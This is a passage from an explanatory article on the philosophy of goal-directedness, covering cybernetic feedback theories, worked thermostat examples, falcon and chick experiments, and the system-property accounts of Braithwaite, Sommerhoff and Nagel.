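# Goal-directedness without intentions: negative feedback, system-property theories and the ascription of goals to machines, organisms and non-living processes

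## What does it mean to say that a process has a goal?

A system or process is goal-directed when its behaviour is directed at some outcome, whether or not it reaches it. People describe themselves and animals this way without much thought, as biologists do kidneys and engineers do thermostats and torpedoes. Teleology, from the Greek *telos* (end or goal), is the wider practice of describing or explaining something by the end it serves or is directed at. Philosophers have disputed teleology since Plato and Aristotle. A narrower question became pressing in the 1940s, as industry and war produced more and more machines that chased targets or held a steady speed: can a system literally have a goal because of its organisation and behaviour, independently of anyone's intentions?

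A falcon chasing a pigeon swerves when the pigeon swerves and flies around any tree in its way. A heat-seeking missile follows an aircraft in much the same way. Tugby (2024), in *The property of goal-directedness*, compares the two and asks what they have in common that would make it right to say that both have goals.

The same steering rule, with different settings, describes both a falcon chasing a target and a guided missile. Brighton, Chapman and colleagues (2021), in *Attack behaviour in naive gyrfalcons is modelled by the same guidance law*, released captive-bred gyrfalcons after a small remotely piloted aircraft with food strapped to its back. Apart from one flight at a swung lure, the birds had never chased anything through the air. Their paths fitted proportional navigation, a rule that engineers use in guided missiles. The line from the bird to its target rotates as the two move,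 and under this rule the bird turns at *N* times the rate of that rotation, where *N* is a constant. In 18 of the 20 flights in the final sample, the rule reproduced a stretch of at least two seconds with an average error of no more than 1% of the distance flown. *N* is typically between 3 and 5 for missiles, and its median was 2.6 for experienced peregrine falcons and 1.2 for the novice gyrfalcons. A lower *N* means slower turns and a longer route to the target. We can learn little about what goes on in a falcon's head from the fit between its flight path and a formula.

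A thermostat regulates a room's temperature without intending to. It turns the heating on when the room cools below the setting and off when the room is warm enough. This is negative feedback, a causal loop in which a deviation from some value produces a change that reduces the deviation.

A marble released anywhere on the side of a bowl rolls down, overshoots, rolls back and eventually settles at the bottom. After a nudge, it settles there again.

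Most people would say that the falcon has a goal and the marble doesn't. Bedau, in *Goal-directed systems and the good*, treats such cases as easy, counting a woodpecker hunting for grubs as goal-directed but not a pendulum returning to rest. People agree less about the cases in between. Tugby, in *Teleology*, counts thermostats and snake plants as arguably goal-directed, and allows that the water cycle might be too.

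Even the easy verdicts are difficult to justify. The marble, like the falcon, reaches the same outcome from many starting points (plasticity) and makes up for disturbances along the way (persistence). It also moves according to a formula. So the falcon's tendency to end up in the same sort of place isn't enough to distinguish it from the marble.

### Goal, function, purpose and intention

Everyday speech runs these four words together. One thermostat can supply an example of each.

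A goal is the outcome towards which the behaviour of a whole system is directed. A thermostat's goal, if it has one, is a room at 20°C. A function is what a part does for the system, as the bimetallic strip inside the thermostat gauges the temperature. A purpose is what somebody made the thing for, or uses it for. The manufacturer built the thermostat to keep people comfortable, and the owner of an empty cottage may use it to stop the pipes freezing. An intention is a state of mind, such as the owner's when she turns down the dial meaning to spend less on heating this winter.

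Tugby notes that coat pegs and fridge magnets perform functions when we use them but are far too simple to have goals of their own. A system can also have a goal without having a function, if it isn't part of anything larger whose goal it could contribute to. Within an organism, goals and functions usually occur together. For example, a mammal's kidneys and muscles keep the water content of its blood steady, which is the goal of that system, and by doing so they help the animal survive.

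Purposes and goals come apart as well. The physiologist Arturo Rosenblueth, the mathematician Norbert Wiener and the engineer Julian Bigelow made the point in the paper that started the modern debate. Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow (1943), in *Behavior, Purpose and Teleology*, rejected the idea that all machines are purposeful. A clockmaker designs a clock with a purpose, but there is no final condition towards which the movement of the clock tends. A gun serves many purposes, yet one can fire it at random, and reaching a target is no part of how it works. A roulette wheel exists precisely in order to behave without purpose. A torpedo with a target-seeking mechanism is different, and they called it "intrinsically purposeful". (Their "purposeful" is close to what later writers call goal-directed.)

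"Behavior, Purpose and Teleology" defines purposeful behaviour as behaviour that "may be interpreted as directed to the attainment of a goal", and concedes that the phrase is vague. This definition is in some tension with the paper's claim that a target-seeking torpedo is intrinsically purposeful. If having a goal depends on interpretation, the goal might lie with the person watching the torpedo, whereas an intrinsic purpose would belong to the torpedo whoever is watching.

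Tugby gives two reasons why the theorists who followed Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow resisted the view that a missile's goal derives only from the intentions of the engineers who built it. First, a system with the right organisation might come about by accident, and it would arguably still be goal-directed. Second, a machine's goal can differ from the one its designer had in mind. In a 1950 paper, Rosenblueth and Wiener imagined a weapon whose organisation leads it to kill innocent people, contrary to the designer's intentions. This second reason is less decisive than it looks, because someone who thinks the design determines the goal can reply that the weapon still has the goal of hitting the enemy and is malfunctioning. Whether a system that reliably does the wrong thing has the wrong goal, or has the right goal and a fault, depends on what gives a system its goal.

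### How can a later event explain an earlier one?

"The falcon banks left in order to catch the pigeon" explains a present event by something that has not happened yet. Causes normally come before their effects. If the catch explains the turn, it seems that the catch must cause an earlier event, and hardly anybody believes that this happens in nature. Rosenblueth and colleagues thought this was the main reason teleology had a low standing in science. The worry is much older than their paper; Tugby reports a suggestion that it goes back to Spinoza's *Ethics*.

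Now suppose that the pigeon gets away. There is never a catch, so the explanation cannot appeal even to a future event. Yet the falcon was surely after the pigeon, and until the last second its flight may have been just like one that ended in a kill. It would be strange if two identical stretches of flight had different explanations because of what happened afterwards. Brighton and colleagues recorded three flights that ended without an interception and left them out of their analysis, but nobody would conclude that those birds were not chasing anything. Some searches even have an object that could never be found, as when scientists look for a chemical element that does not exist.

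Tugby uses such cases to answer the worry. A knife that never cuts anything still has the function of cutting, so its function can't consist in the influence of some future cut and must concern what the knife can do now. The same reply works for goals, and proportional navigation shows how it might apply in practice. Under the rule, the falcon's turn depends only on how fast the line of sight is rotating at present, and the formula contains no term for the interception.

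*Teleology and the Concepts of Causation* (1990) reaches a similar conclusion by analysing Aristotle's "final cause", the end for the sake of which something happens. It divides the final cause into two components and argues that one of them breaks no accepted rule of science and corresponds to the negative feedback loop.

So the problem of backward causation is easily answered, but the answer leaves a harder question. If all the causes of the falcon's flight are in the present or the past, what makes the flight a pursuit of the pigeon when the falcon never catches one?

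The question is easy to answer for human action. Somebody who reaches for a glass of water has the outcome in mind beforehand, so the thought can cause the movement. Rosenblueth and colleagues themselves based the concept of purpose on our awareness of voluntary activity. When we decide to drink, they wrote, we select a purpose, and the particular muscle contractions follow automatically. It is much less clear that a missile has an outcome in mind, and a thermostat seems to have no thoughts at all. People who wanted to find real goals outside the human mind have often had to add something else, either the mind of a human or divine designer or a life force found only in organisms.

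### Four tests for an account of goals

The theories that grew out of the 1943 paper were attempts to say what goal-directedness is in causal terms alone, without any of these extras. If such a reductive theory succeeds, a complete description of the falcon or the missile can leave out the words "goal", "purpose" and "intention" without losing any facts. The falcon still really has a goal on this view, and facts about mechanism and behaviour make it true that it does. Tugby observes that appealing to the designer would defeat the purpose of a reductive theory even if it gave the right answers, since it would explain one teleological notion, the goal, by another, the intention.

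Four tests apply to any such account, and most of the objections in the literature come down to failing one of them.

The account should classify the clear cases correctly, counting the falcon as goal-directed and the marble as not. Tugby sets a similar requirement for theories of function, which he wants to match ordinary and scientific usage at least roughly. Because the match need only be rough, a theory that did everything else well might be justified in departing from common opinion about thermostats, and perhaps even about marbles. But it could not deny that the falcon has a goal and still be a theory of goals.

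A definition of having a goal should also allow for failure. Rosenblueth and colleagues described a machine that steers towards a moving light but overcorrects, swinging too far one way, then further the other, until it misses. A missile may miss because its target aircraft has released decoys. If a definition required a system to reach its goal in order to have one, neither machine would count as having a goal when it missed.

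An account of goal-directedness should also pick out one goal among many. Tugby describes a baby crying at night while his parents sleep through it. If nobody comes, the crying fits a desire for milk, for company or to play equally well, although there is presumably a fact about which it was. The gyrfalcons raise the same difficulty in a milder form, since their flight path would be the same whether they were after the aircraft, the food on its back or the bird they perhaps took it for. Even a long record of behaviour may not help. Tugby reports an example from the philosopher Douglas Ehring, who imagined a bird of prey that systematically misses its aim and wounds its victims without killing them, so that, judged by results alone, its goal is to wound.

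Finally, the account must not use the notion it explains, and many attempted repairs fail this requirement. Suppose that someone defines the falcon's goal as whatever outcome the falcon would reach under suitable conditions. The definition must then exclude conditions such as a hailstorm, which would drive the falcon off, or a sudden offer of easier food. But the natural way to sum up the unsuitable conditions is to say that they change the falcon's goal or interfere with it, which makes the definition circular.

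Allowing for failure can make it harder for a theory to specify which goal a system has. When a theory requires that the goal be reached, the goal can be identified from the outcome that occurred. Without that requirement, many outcomes that never occurred become candidates, and the theory needs another criterion for choosing among them.

Attempts to choose usually rely on counterfactuals, dispositions, or both. A counterfactual is a statement about what would have happened in circumstances that did not occur, such as "if the pigeon had swerved right, the falcon would have followed". A disposition, or power, is a tendency to behave in a certain way in certain circumstances. A fragile glass, for example, has a disposition to break when struck, even if nothing ever strikes it.

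That leaves the question of which facts about the falcon, or about its surroundings, give it the goal it has. The main candidates are these:

- the organisation of the system as it is now, together with the behaviour that results;
- a representation, meaning an internal state that stands for the outcome and helps to steer behaviour towards it;
- a history, in which natural selection or a designer favoured systems of that kind because of what earlier ones did;
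- a benefit that the outcome brings to the system itself or to somebody who uses it, which is the candidate that Bedau defends;
- the stance of an observer, who takes an interest in the outcome or finds it useful to describe the system as having a goal.

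## How does negative feedback produce goal-seeking behaviour?

The simplest organisation that might give a system a goal is a negative feedback loop. Pickering's *The Birth of Cybernetics* traces this idea to Wiener and Bigelow's failed wartime attempt to build an anti-aircraft predictor, a device to forecast where an enemy aircraft would be by the time a shell got there. The project led Wiener to think of purposeful behaviour as the work of systems that reduce the gap between the present state and an intended one, in this case between the aircraft and the exploding shells. According to Cziko's *The Engineering of Purpose*, Rosenblueth had learned about regulation in living bodies while working with Walter Cannon, the physiologist who coined "homeostasis" for the body's maintenance of a steady internal state.

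### The classification of 1943

Rosenblueth and colleagues wanted to study machines and animals by the same method, so they looked only at an object's inputs and outputs and ignored its internal structure. They defined "behaviour" as any change of an entity with respect to its surroundings. That covers almost everything, so they narrowed it down with a series of divisions. Each row below divides only the first class in the row above.

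| Division | What decides it | An example of each |
|---|---|---|
| Active or passive | Whether the object itself supplies the energy of its output | A homing torpedo; a thrown stone |
| Purposeful or random | Whether one can interpret the behaviour as directed at a final condition | A homing torpedo; a roulette wheel |
| Feedback or non-feedback | Whether signals from the goal modify the behaviour while it is going on | A machine that follows a light; a snake striking at a frog |
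| Predictive or non-predictive | Whether the object extrapolates the path of its target | A cat that runs to where the mouse will be; an amoeba that follows a moving source |

Predictions also differ in order. The cat makes a first-order prediction, because it predicts only the mouse's path. Throwing a stone at a moving target takes a second-order prediction, because the thrower has to foresee the paths of both the target and the stone. Shooting with a bow or a sling takes a still higher order. The paper speculates that humans may differ from other mammals partly in how high an order of prediction they can make.

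Rosenblueth and colleagues reserve the word "teleological" for feedback behaviour, which is controlled by the error of the reaction. The error is the difference between the state of the object at any time and "the final state interpreted as the purpose". They mean only negative feedback, and exclude the positive kind, which adds to a signal instead of correcting it. Positive feedback makes a microphone howl when it is too close to its own loudspeaker.

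The energy test at the top of the table rules out the marble in the bowl, because a rolling marble is passive, and that looks like a merit. But "Behavior, Purpose and Teleology" also lists a soaring bird as passive, because the energy stays in the air outside it. Only active behaviour divides into purposeful and random, which has the odd result that a buzzard flying towards a carcass could count as purposeful when it flapped its wings but not when it glided. The paper admits that each division picks out one interesting feature arbitrarily.

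The definition itself has a more serious difficulty. It is precise about how an error controls behaviour, but an error is a distance from a final state, and that state is still the one somebody "interpreted as the purpose". So feedback explains how a system pursues a goal once we know which state is the goal.

### Going round the loop

Yin (2013), in *Restoring Purpose in Behavior*, describes a feedback controller as three components and an environment. In a heated room they work like this:

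1. A sensor registers the temperature of the room.
2. A comparator subtracts that reading from a reference value, the set point. The difference is the error.
3. An output device, the heater, turns the error into heat.
4. The heat warms the room, which changes what the sensor registers.

People used negative feedback long before there was a theory of it. In the third century BC Ktesibios, a mechanic in Alexandria, needed a constant flow of water for a clock, so he used a float and valve, which *The Engineering of Purpose* compares to a modern toilet tank. When the water drops, the float drops with it and opens the valve; as the tank refills, the float rises and shuts the valve. James Watt's governor of 1788 controlled the speed of a steam engine in a similar way. Two metal balls on a spinning shaft swing outwards as the engine speeds up, and their movement partly closes the steam valve.

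A little arithmetic shows how well such a loop can work. Let *T* be the temperature of a room in degrees Celsius and *T*_out the temperature outside, measure time in hours, and suppose that the heater's output varies smoothly with the error instead of switching on and off:

d*T*/d*t* = −0.1(*T* − *T*_out) + 0.9(20 − *T*)

The first term is the heat that leaks through the walls, in proportion to the temperature difference between inside and outside. The second is the heater's output, which rises the further the room is below its set point of 20. The temperature stops changing when the two terms cancel, which happens at *T* = 18 + 0.1*T*_out.

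When it is 0 degrees outside, the room settles at 18. When it is −10 outside, the room settles at 17. An unheated room would become as cold as the street, so its temperature would fall by the full 10 degrees, but the feedback loop reduces the drop to 1 degree.

The room never gets to 20, and it can't. At 18 degrees the error is 2, which makes the heater supply 1.8 degrees an hour, exactly what the walls are losing. If the room did reach 20, the error would be zero, the heater would stop and the room would cool. Engineers can close this gap, for example by making the heater respond to the accumulated error as well as the present one. Still, it matters for the theory of goals that the value a system corrects towards and the value it actually reaches can differ indefinitely. Somebody who identified the goal by watching where the room settled would say 18 today and 17 tomorrow. (Whether the 20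 on the dial represents a goal is a separate question.)

A negative feedback loop can correct for a disturbance without identifying its cause. Yin points out that a thermostat senses only the current temperature, whether the disturbance is snow on the roof or a fire in the bedroom. As a result, its output follows the disturbances more closely than its input. In the example, the room cools by only one degree while the heater's output rises by half, from 1.8 to 2.7 degrees an hour. Yin argues that psychologists who look for a function from stimulus to response make no progress with control systems because the response keeps the stimulus nearly constant.

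Feedback can also compensate for faults inside a system. In 1927 Harold Black, an engineer at Bell Laboratories, wanted to amplify telephone signals in undersea cables, where vacuum tubes would age for twenty years without being replaced. He built amplifiers with far more amplification than they needed and used negative feedback to remove most of it. Changes in the tubes then barely affected the signal.

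Like the falcon's steering rule, the equation refers only to the present. But with 0 degrees outside, its two terms add up to d*T*/d*t* = −(*T* − 18), which would equally well describe an object cooling to 18 degrees with no heater or sensor, so it raises the same problem as the marble.

### When corrections make matters worse

A heater of strength 0.9 leaves an error of 2 degrees, and in the equation a stronger heater leaves a smaller error. At strength 9.9, the room settles at 19.8 degrees when it is 0 outside and at 19.7 when it is −10. But making corrections as strong as possible causes problems in practice, because real corrections take time. A radiator stays hot after the boiler has stopped, and a turning machine keeps turning for a moment after the signal to straighten up.

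Suppose a system repeatedly measures its error and then makes a single correction 2.5 times as large. If the error is 2, the system makes a correction of 5, which leaves an error of −3. The next correction is 7.5 in the other direction, which leaves an error of 4.5, and the one after that leaves −6.75. The system moves further from the target each time, even though every correction is in the right direction.

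In general, if each correction is *k* times the error, the new error is (1 − *k*) times the old one. When *k* is between 0 and 1, the system approaches its target from one side. When *k* is between 1 and 2, it overshoots, but by less each time. With *k* = 1.5, for example, an error of 2 becomes −1 and then 0.5. When *k* is 2, the same initial error alternates between 2 and −2 for ever, and when *k* is above 2, the swings grow.

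In the 1943 paper, the machine that chases a moving light and misses it swings in this way. Rosenblueth and colleagues describe its feedback as "inadequately damped" and say it becomes positive for certain frequencies of oscillation. If a correction arrives half a swing late, the error has changed sign by then, so a push that would have reduced the error increases it.

They saw the same pattern in patients with damage to the cerebellum, a part of the brain at the back of the skull. Such a patient shows no obvious disorder at rest. When he is asked to carry a glass of water to his mouth, his hand swings more and more widely as the glass gets closer, until the water spills. They suggested that the main job of the cerebellum is to control the feedback involved in purposeful movement. The evidence is only a resemblance between two oscillations, but resemblances like this made people take the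 theory seriously.

The patient surely has the goal of drinking. But if his feedback has become positive, the definition of teleological behaviour as "behavior controlled by negative feed-back" no longer strictly covers what his arm is doing. One could use the looser wording, that the error controls the behaviour, which is true of the patient and the machine even while they miss, but then reducing the error is no longer part of the definition.

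### The chicks that chased their food away

William Powers held that organisms are closed loops that carry out their intentions by negative feedback. If so, it should be possible to disable an animal by reversing the sign of the feedback, without altering the animal itself. Powers (1978) complained that the arguments about inner purposes, including those of Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow, were all qualitative and had settled nothing.

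In *An approach through the looking-glass*, Hershberger (1986) reports a test with forty newly hatched cockerel chicks. He trained them to eat from a food cup when they were four days old, then put each hungry chick alone in a long, narrow alley with the cup. Photocells tracked the chick's silhouette and drove a motor that moved the cup in the same direction as the chick. The cup moved twice as far as the chick for twenty of them and half as far for the other twenty.

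Suppose a chick 10 cm from the cup steps 1 cm towards it. If the cup moves half as far in the same direction, the gap shrinks to 9.5 cm, and the chick will reach the cup after walking 20 cm. If the cup moves twice as far, the gap grows to 11 cm. The chick can then reach its food only by walking away from the cup, which will catch up with it after it has walked 10 cm.

Hershberger also varied how much of the scene moved. For some chicks only the cup moved, and for others the cup was attached to a moving box that enclosed them and made up everything they could see. That made four groups of ten. Each chick had ten trials a day for ten days, and a trial counted as a success if the chick reached the cup within a minute. On the last day, each chick had ten more trials with the tracking turned off.

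| What moved | Distance compared with the chick's | Successful trials | Successful trials with tracking off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everything visible | Twice | 22% | 97% |
| Everything visible | Half | 94% | 96% |
| The cup alone | Twice | 35% | 100% |
| The cup alone | Half | 99% | 100% |

No chick with reversed feedback did as well over the test trials as any chick in the corresponding control group. The controls' situation was also strange, because their food backed away as they approached, but this changed only the size of the feedback and did little harm. So strangeness alone can't explain why reversing the feedback's sign ruined the behaviour.

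Five of the ten chicks in the hardest condition never got past the easiest starting position, 7.6 cm from the cup. They averaged less than one success in ten, and the more active ones chased the cup down the alley until it tripped a safety switch that turned off the light. When only the cup moved, the chicks at first learned to walk to glitter tape on the wall that marked the right spot, then turn and eat. Later they began to turn too soon, and most of their running became a circular chase after the cup.

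One bird in the hardest condition, chick No. 3, succeeded in 54 of its last 60 trials. It faced the side wall with its neck stretched and sidestepped until the glitter tape above the cup was straight ahead, then lowered its head and ate. According to Hershberger, the apparatus had reversed only what the chick saw, while its sense of its own movements was normal, so it could run through a fixed pattern of steps as long as it didn't look at the food. When it stopped in the wrong place and lowered its head, it chased the cup away as the other chicks did.

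Hershberger takes the experiment to confirm Powers's thesis, in particular the claim that a chick selects what it is going to see (the cup looming larger) while its muscles do whatever brings that about. The results are good evidence that the chick's approach depends on continuous visual feedback with a fixed sign, but weaker evidence for intended perceptions, because a chick that only followed a rule to walk towards visible food would have chased the cup just as unsuccessfully. The birds were also very young and had hardly walked before, and Hershberger grants that an animal might eventually reorganise itself.

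The experiment also counts against the idea that having a goal is simply being under negative feedback. Hershberger switched between the conditions by exchanging two pulleys. Because part of the feedback loop runs through the alley, nothing inside a chick needs to differ for the loop to increase the error instead of reducing it. Yet a chick sprinting after a cup that it is itself driving away is clearly pursuing food. If its goal consisted in negative feedback, it would have lost the goal when the pulleys were exchanged. A defender of the theory would have to say that the chick has the goal because its feedback would be negative in normal surroundings, which is a claim about circumstances other than the actual ones.

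### Taylor's criticism and the reply

The philosopher Richard Taylor objected to the 1943 paper on more basic grounds. In *Comments on a Mechanistic Conception of Purposefulness*, Taylor (1950) thought that the rise of cybernetics had given the paper an importance nobody could have foreseen. Cybernetics, the study of control and communication in animals and machines, took its name from Wiener's *Cybernetics* (1948). Taylor went through the 1943 paper's definitions one by one.

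Taylor observed that if behaviour is any change of an entity with respect to its surroundings, then a static object "behaves" whenever the things around it move, as a parked car would when traffic goes by. This is correct but fairly harmless, since the next division of the classification excludes the parked car because it supplies no energy.

Taylor's objection to the definition of a goal is more serious. The 1943 paper defines a goal as a final condition in which the object "reaches a definite correlation in time or in space" with another object or event. Taylor noted that the paper never explains "correlation", which ordinarily means only that two things are related to each other. But everything that comes to rest has some spatial relation to something. A boulder that rolls into a ditch has reached a definite position relative to it, so the definition alone gives no reason to deny that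 the ditch was the boulder's goal. Taylor also suspected that nobody could identify the goal of an inanimate process without tacitly bringing in human purposes.

The definition also fits a thermostat badly. A torpedo homes in on a ship, which gives off signals. No object in the heated room corresponds to 20 degrees, and the sensor receives signals from the air at its current temperature. Yin agrees that feedback explains purpose, but thinks that the founders of cybernetics did not understand how control systems operate, and calls their models "fatally flawed". On his account, a control system compares its input with a reference value inside the system. A thermostat's user sets this value, whereas an organism's reference values are its own.

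Rosenblueth and Wiener replied to Taylor in the same year with *Purposeful and Non-Purposeful Behavior*, remarking that he seemed to object to nearly everything in their earlier paper. *The Engineering of Purpose* quotes their best example, in which a car follows a man along a road with the clear purpose of running him down. They ask whether our analysis of the car's behaviour would be importantly different if mechanical sense organs and controls were guiding it instead of a human driver.

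This is a good argument about evidence. The man on the road would judge the car's purpose by whether it turned when he turned, and he would be right to jump out of its way without first finding out who was driving. The example is a weaker answer to Taylor, because it takes the "clear purpose" for granted. Drivers who wanted to kill the man, frighten him or return his lost wallet might all follow him in the same way for quite some distance. A driver's intention would settle which purpose it was, but if there is only a mechanism, something about the mechanism has to settle it, and neither the car's path nor its steering by feedback seems to be enough.

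### Is feedback necessary?

The 1943 paper comes close to contradicting itself on whether purposeful behaviour always needs feedback. It says that all purposeful behaviour "may be considered to require negative feed-back", but in the next few lines it describes purposeful behaviour without any, such as a frog's strike at a fly. The strike is probably over before a nerve impulse could travel from the frog's eye to its brain and on to its muscles, so nothing the frog sees after it starts can alter the movement.

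"Behavior, Purpose and Teleology" argues that all purposeful behaviour requires negative feedback because some signals from the goal are necessary at some time to direct the behaviour. A frog striking at a fly does need such a signal, since it has to see the fly to aim. But a signal that arrives before the movement, with none following it, doesn't form a feedback loop, because it tells the frog where the fly is without giving it any information about its error.

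Regulators can work like this too. In what engineers call feedforward, a controller measures a disturbance and counteracts it before any error arises. The heater in the example could be replaced with one connected only to a thermometer outside the house. It would supply 0.1(20 − *T*_out) degrees an hour, which is exactly what a room at 20 degrees loses through its walls. It would supply 2 degrees an hour when the outside temperature was 0 and 3 when it was −10, and the room would settle at 20 in both cases. The feedback heater could manage only 18 and 17, because it ran only when there was an error.

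If an open window makes the room lose heat twice as fast when it is 0 degrees outside, the feedforward heater still supplies 2 degrees an hour, because its thermometer reading hasn't changed, and the room cools to 10 degrees. With the feedback heater, which responds to the cold, the room settles at about 16.4 degrees.

Yin makes the much stronger claim that a feedforward thermostat couldn't control a room's temperature even with a very powerful computer, since it would have to predict the disturbances from the season or the colour of the leaves. Limbs would be even harder to control this way, he argues, because the brain would need the masses of the arm's segments, the properties of the muscles and a good deal of trigonometry, all in real time. He draws on the Russian physiologist Nicholai Bernstein, who argued that ten identical commands to a runner's muscles would produce ten different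 and ugly steps, because the forces acting on the legs are never quite the same.

The argument shows that feedforward can't fully account for behaviour in an unpredictable world. Feedforward can still beat simple feedback when one known disturbance causes most of the error, as in the example before the window opened. The argument also doesn't show that the frog has no goal. Chick No. 3 reached its food mostly by a fixed pattern of steps with a cue for stopping, and no one would say that it wanted food less than the other chicks did.

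A defender of feedback could reply that a frog that misses can strike again, so error guides the frog over a series of strikes even if it guides no single one. That may well be true, but the reply depends on looking for the loop over a longer period, and with enough freedom to choose the period, one might find a loop almost anywhere.

### Finding the loop

Wimsatt (1970), in *Some Problems with the Concept of ‘Feedback’*, noted that Taylor and other critics attacked the behaviourist assumptions of the 1943 paper and its use of the word "teleological", but that both they and their opponents accepted the concept of feedback on more or less intuitive grounds. If goal-directedness is supposed to be an objective fact about a system, and feedback is what makes the system goal-directed, then whether it contains a feedback loop must also be an objective fact.

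The heated room shows why intuition isn't enough. The heater's term in the equation, 0.9(20 − *T*), reduces a deviation from some value, but so does the term for the leaking walls. When the room is warmer than the street, it loses heat and moves closer to the street's temperature. By the bare definition, the wall is therefore a feedback device whose set point is the street's temperature. The same equation can describe a heater offsetting a leak, two loops with different set points, or a single loop that corrects towards 18.

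One way to distinguish the heater from the wall is by what travels round the loop. An early paper in the field, *A Recapitulation of the Theory with a Forecast of Several Extensions*, describes the problem common to organisms and machines as one of signals in closed paths, where information goes round the circuit and energy is immaterial. In the heated room, a weak signal from the sensor controls a large flow of heat from the boiler, whereas heat leaks out through the wall without any such signal.

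An experimenter can test for this kind of arrangement. If the wire from the sensor to the heater is cut, the room's temperature stops resisting changes in the weather, although the air, walls and boiler are unchanged. If the dial is turned, the temperature moves towards a new value. The wall has no such wire to cut. These facts about the room don't depend on who is observing it, so the heater's loop isn't merely a way of interpreting the equation.

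Such tests work best on systems with separate parts. In a toilet tank, a single float senses the water level and moves the valve, and its position on the connecting arm sets the level at which the valve shuts. We can describe the tank as having a sensor, a comparator and an output, but no part serves only as the comparator. Living tissue is probably even harder to divide this way.

A feedback loop is also hard to detect from the outside, which is how the 1943 paper proposed to study systems. As long as only the weather changes, someone who records the outdoor temperature and the heat supplied will find that both the feedback heater and the feedforward heater work harder when it is cold. To tell them apart, the observer has to open a window or look at the wiring. A definition of goal-directedness in terms of feedback therefore depends on a system's internal structure, which Rosenblueth and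 colleagues had begun by leaving out.

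## What is the system-property theory of goals?

A frog that strikes at a fly has no feedback loop to correct its aim once it has started to move, and a heater controlled only by an outdoor thermometer has no feedback loop at all. Yet the frog is surely after the fly, and the heater keeps a room closer to 20 degrees than the feedback heater does, as long as nobody opens a window. If systems like these can have goals, feedback is only one mechanism for having them. The theorists who followed Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow looked for a property that many mechanisms could share.

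The system-property theory holds that goal-directedness consists in a system's present organisation and the behaviour it produces, described only in causal terms. Its classic statements are Gerd Sommerhoff's *Analytical Biology* (1950), R. B. Braithwaite's *Scientific Explanation* (1953) and Ernest Nagel's *The Structure of Science* (1961). The name comes from Nagel's 1977 lectures. According to Okasha (2022), in *Goal Attributions in Biology*, Sommerhoff wanted a single account that covered people acting on purpose, organisms incapable of intentions and inanimate systems. Nagel approved of this aim. Simon (1976), in *A Cybernetic Analysis of Goal-Directedness*, counts all three authors among those who tried to replace words like "goal" and "purpose" with non-teleological ones.

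### Plasticity and persistence

Biologists had described the behaviour in question before philosophers defined it. E. S. Russell, a Scottish marine biologist, wrote a chapter on it in 1945, which the Nature Institute has reprinted as *Goal-Directed Activity in Life* (2018). He picked out active persistence towards a goal, "the use of alternative means towards the same end" and success in the face of difficulties. Tugby points out that Russell's description itself contains the words "goal" and "end". A reductive theory has to make the same points without them, and it does so with two definitions:

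- **Plasticity:** a system is plastic with respect to an outcome if and only if it achieves that outcome from different starting positions or by alternative causal paths.
- **Persistence:** a system is persistent with respect to an outcome if and only if, when a disturbance within a certain range occurs inside or outside it, it makes compensating changes that keep it on a causal path to the outcome.

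A disturbance, in turn, is anything that would prevent the outcome if the system did not compensate for it.

A system can be plastic without being persistent. A frog's strike is plastic because it can hit a fly to its left or to its right, but it isn't persistent, because the frog misses if the fly hops aside at the last moment. Persistence without plasticity is harder to find. A missile that corrects for a gust of wind and still hits its target has taken a different path from the one it would have taken in still air, so a persistent system that succeeds is also plastic.

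Both properties are relative to an outcome. A missile is plastic with respect to hitting an aircraft, but not with respect to passing over a particular village on the way. So an experimenter can guess an outcome, put the system in different situations and see whether it changes its behaviour in ways that produce that outcome. The experimenter doesn't have to know how the system works or what it is for.

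### Braithwaite and Sommerhoff

Braithwaite based his version on the range of conditions under which a system reaches the same goal. Each set of circumstances the system might meet, together with its initial state, leads to a chain of causes and effects. Braithwaite called the collection of those sets whose chains reach the goal the "variancy", and behaviour is plastic when the variancy has more than one member. Tugby notes that, for theorists like Braithwaite, this means different environmental conditions, not just different positions in the same environment.

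The heated room illustrates how one might measure such a range. Suppose the outcome is that the room settles between 16 and 20 degrees. Without heating, it does so only when the outside temperature is also between 16 and 20. With the feedback heater, the room settles at 18 + 0.1*T*_out, which is between 16 and 20 whenever the outside temperature is between −20 and 20. So the heater makes the range ten times as wide, from 4 degrees to 40.

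Even the unheated room has a narrow range. Any width chosen as the point where a system begins to have a goal would be arbitrary, and Tugby reports that Rosenblueth and Wiener, Braithwaite and Nagel all concluded that plasticity and persistence come in degrees. Braithwaite's range also covers only the conditions under which a system succeeds, not how it succeeds. People often estimate the range from past successes, and the philosopher Israel Scheffler later criticized this reliance.

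Sommerhoff's central notion, "directive correlation", describes a match between a system's response and its surroundings. An earlier event or condition, which Sommerhoff called the "coenetic variable", affects both, and they then jointly produce the outcome. The response is directively correlated with the surroundings if, over a range of values that this variable might have had, the response would have changed along with the surroundings so that the two still produced the outcome. A response that didn't match the surroundings would not have produced it.

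The heater with the outdoor thermometer fits this description well. The outdoor temperature is the shared cause of the heat the walls lose and the heat the heater supplies. In a room at 20 degrees the two match, at 2 degrees an hour when it is 0 outside and 3 when it is −10. If we swapped the heater's two outputs, the room would settle at 30 degrees on the milder day and 10 on the colder one. The correlation over a range of weather distinguishes this heater from one stuck at 2 degrees an hour, which would also bring the room to 20 degrees when it was 0 outside.

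The frog also fits Sommerhoff's account, because the fly's position when the frog takes aim affects both where the fly will be a moment later and where the frog strikes. Neither the frog nor the heater has to receive a signal about the result, so the account covers systems without feedback as well as systems with it.

### Nagel's analysis on a small example

Nagel built his analysis of 1961 out of the parts of a system and their states. Following Tugby, we can set it out in this way:

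1. *S* is the system, and *G* is a state that *S* is in or could get into. *G* must be distinctive of *S*, and not merely a state it happens to be in.
2. *A*, *B*, *C* and so on are the parts whose states are causally relevant to whether *S* is in *G*. A variable records the state of each part, and the list of their values at a moment gives the state of the whole system.
3. A "primary variation" is a change in one variable that would take *S* out of *G* if the other variables kept their values.
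4. *S* is "directively organised" towards *G* if, when a primary variation occurs, the other parts change in such a way that *S* is later in *G* or tending towards it.

For example, three pumps might feed a tank, where *G* is a total flow of 10 litres a minute. They start at 3, 3 and 4 litres a minute. Then a fault speeds pump *A* up to 5.

| | *A* | *B* | *C* | Total | In *G*? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
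| At the start | 3 | 3 | 4 | 10 | Yes |
| *A* speeds up | 5 | 3 | 4 | 12 | No |
| *B* and *C* slow down | 5 | 2 | 3 | 10 | Yes |

The rise in *A* is a primary variation, because the total would have stayed at 12 if *B* and *C* had carried on as before. The drop in *B* and *C* compensates for it. They could also have gone to 1 and 4, or to 4 and 1, since they only need to add up to 5.

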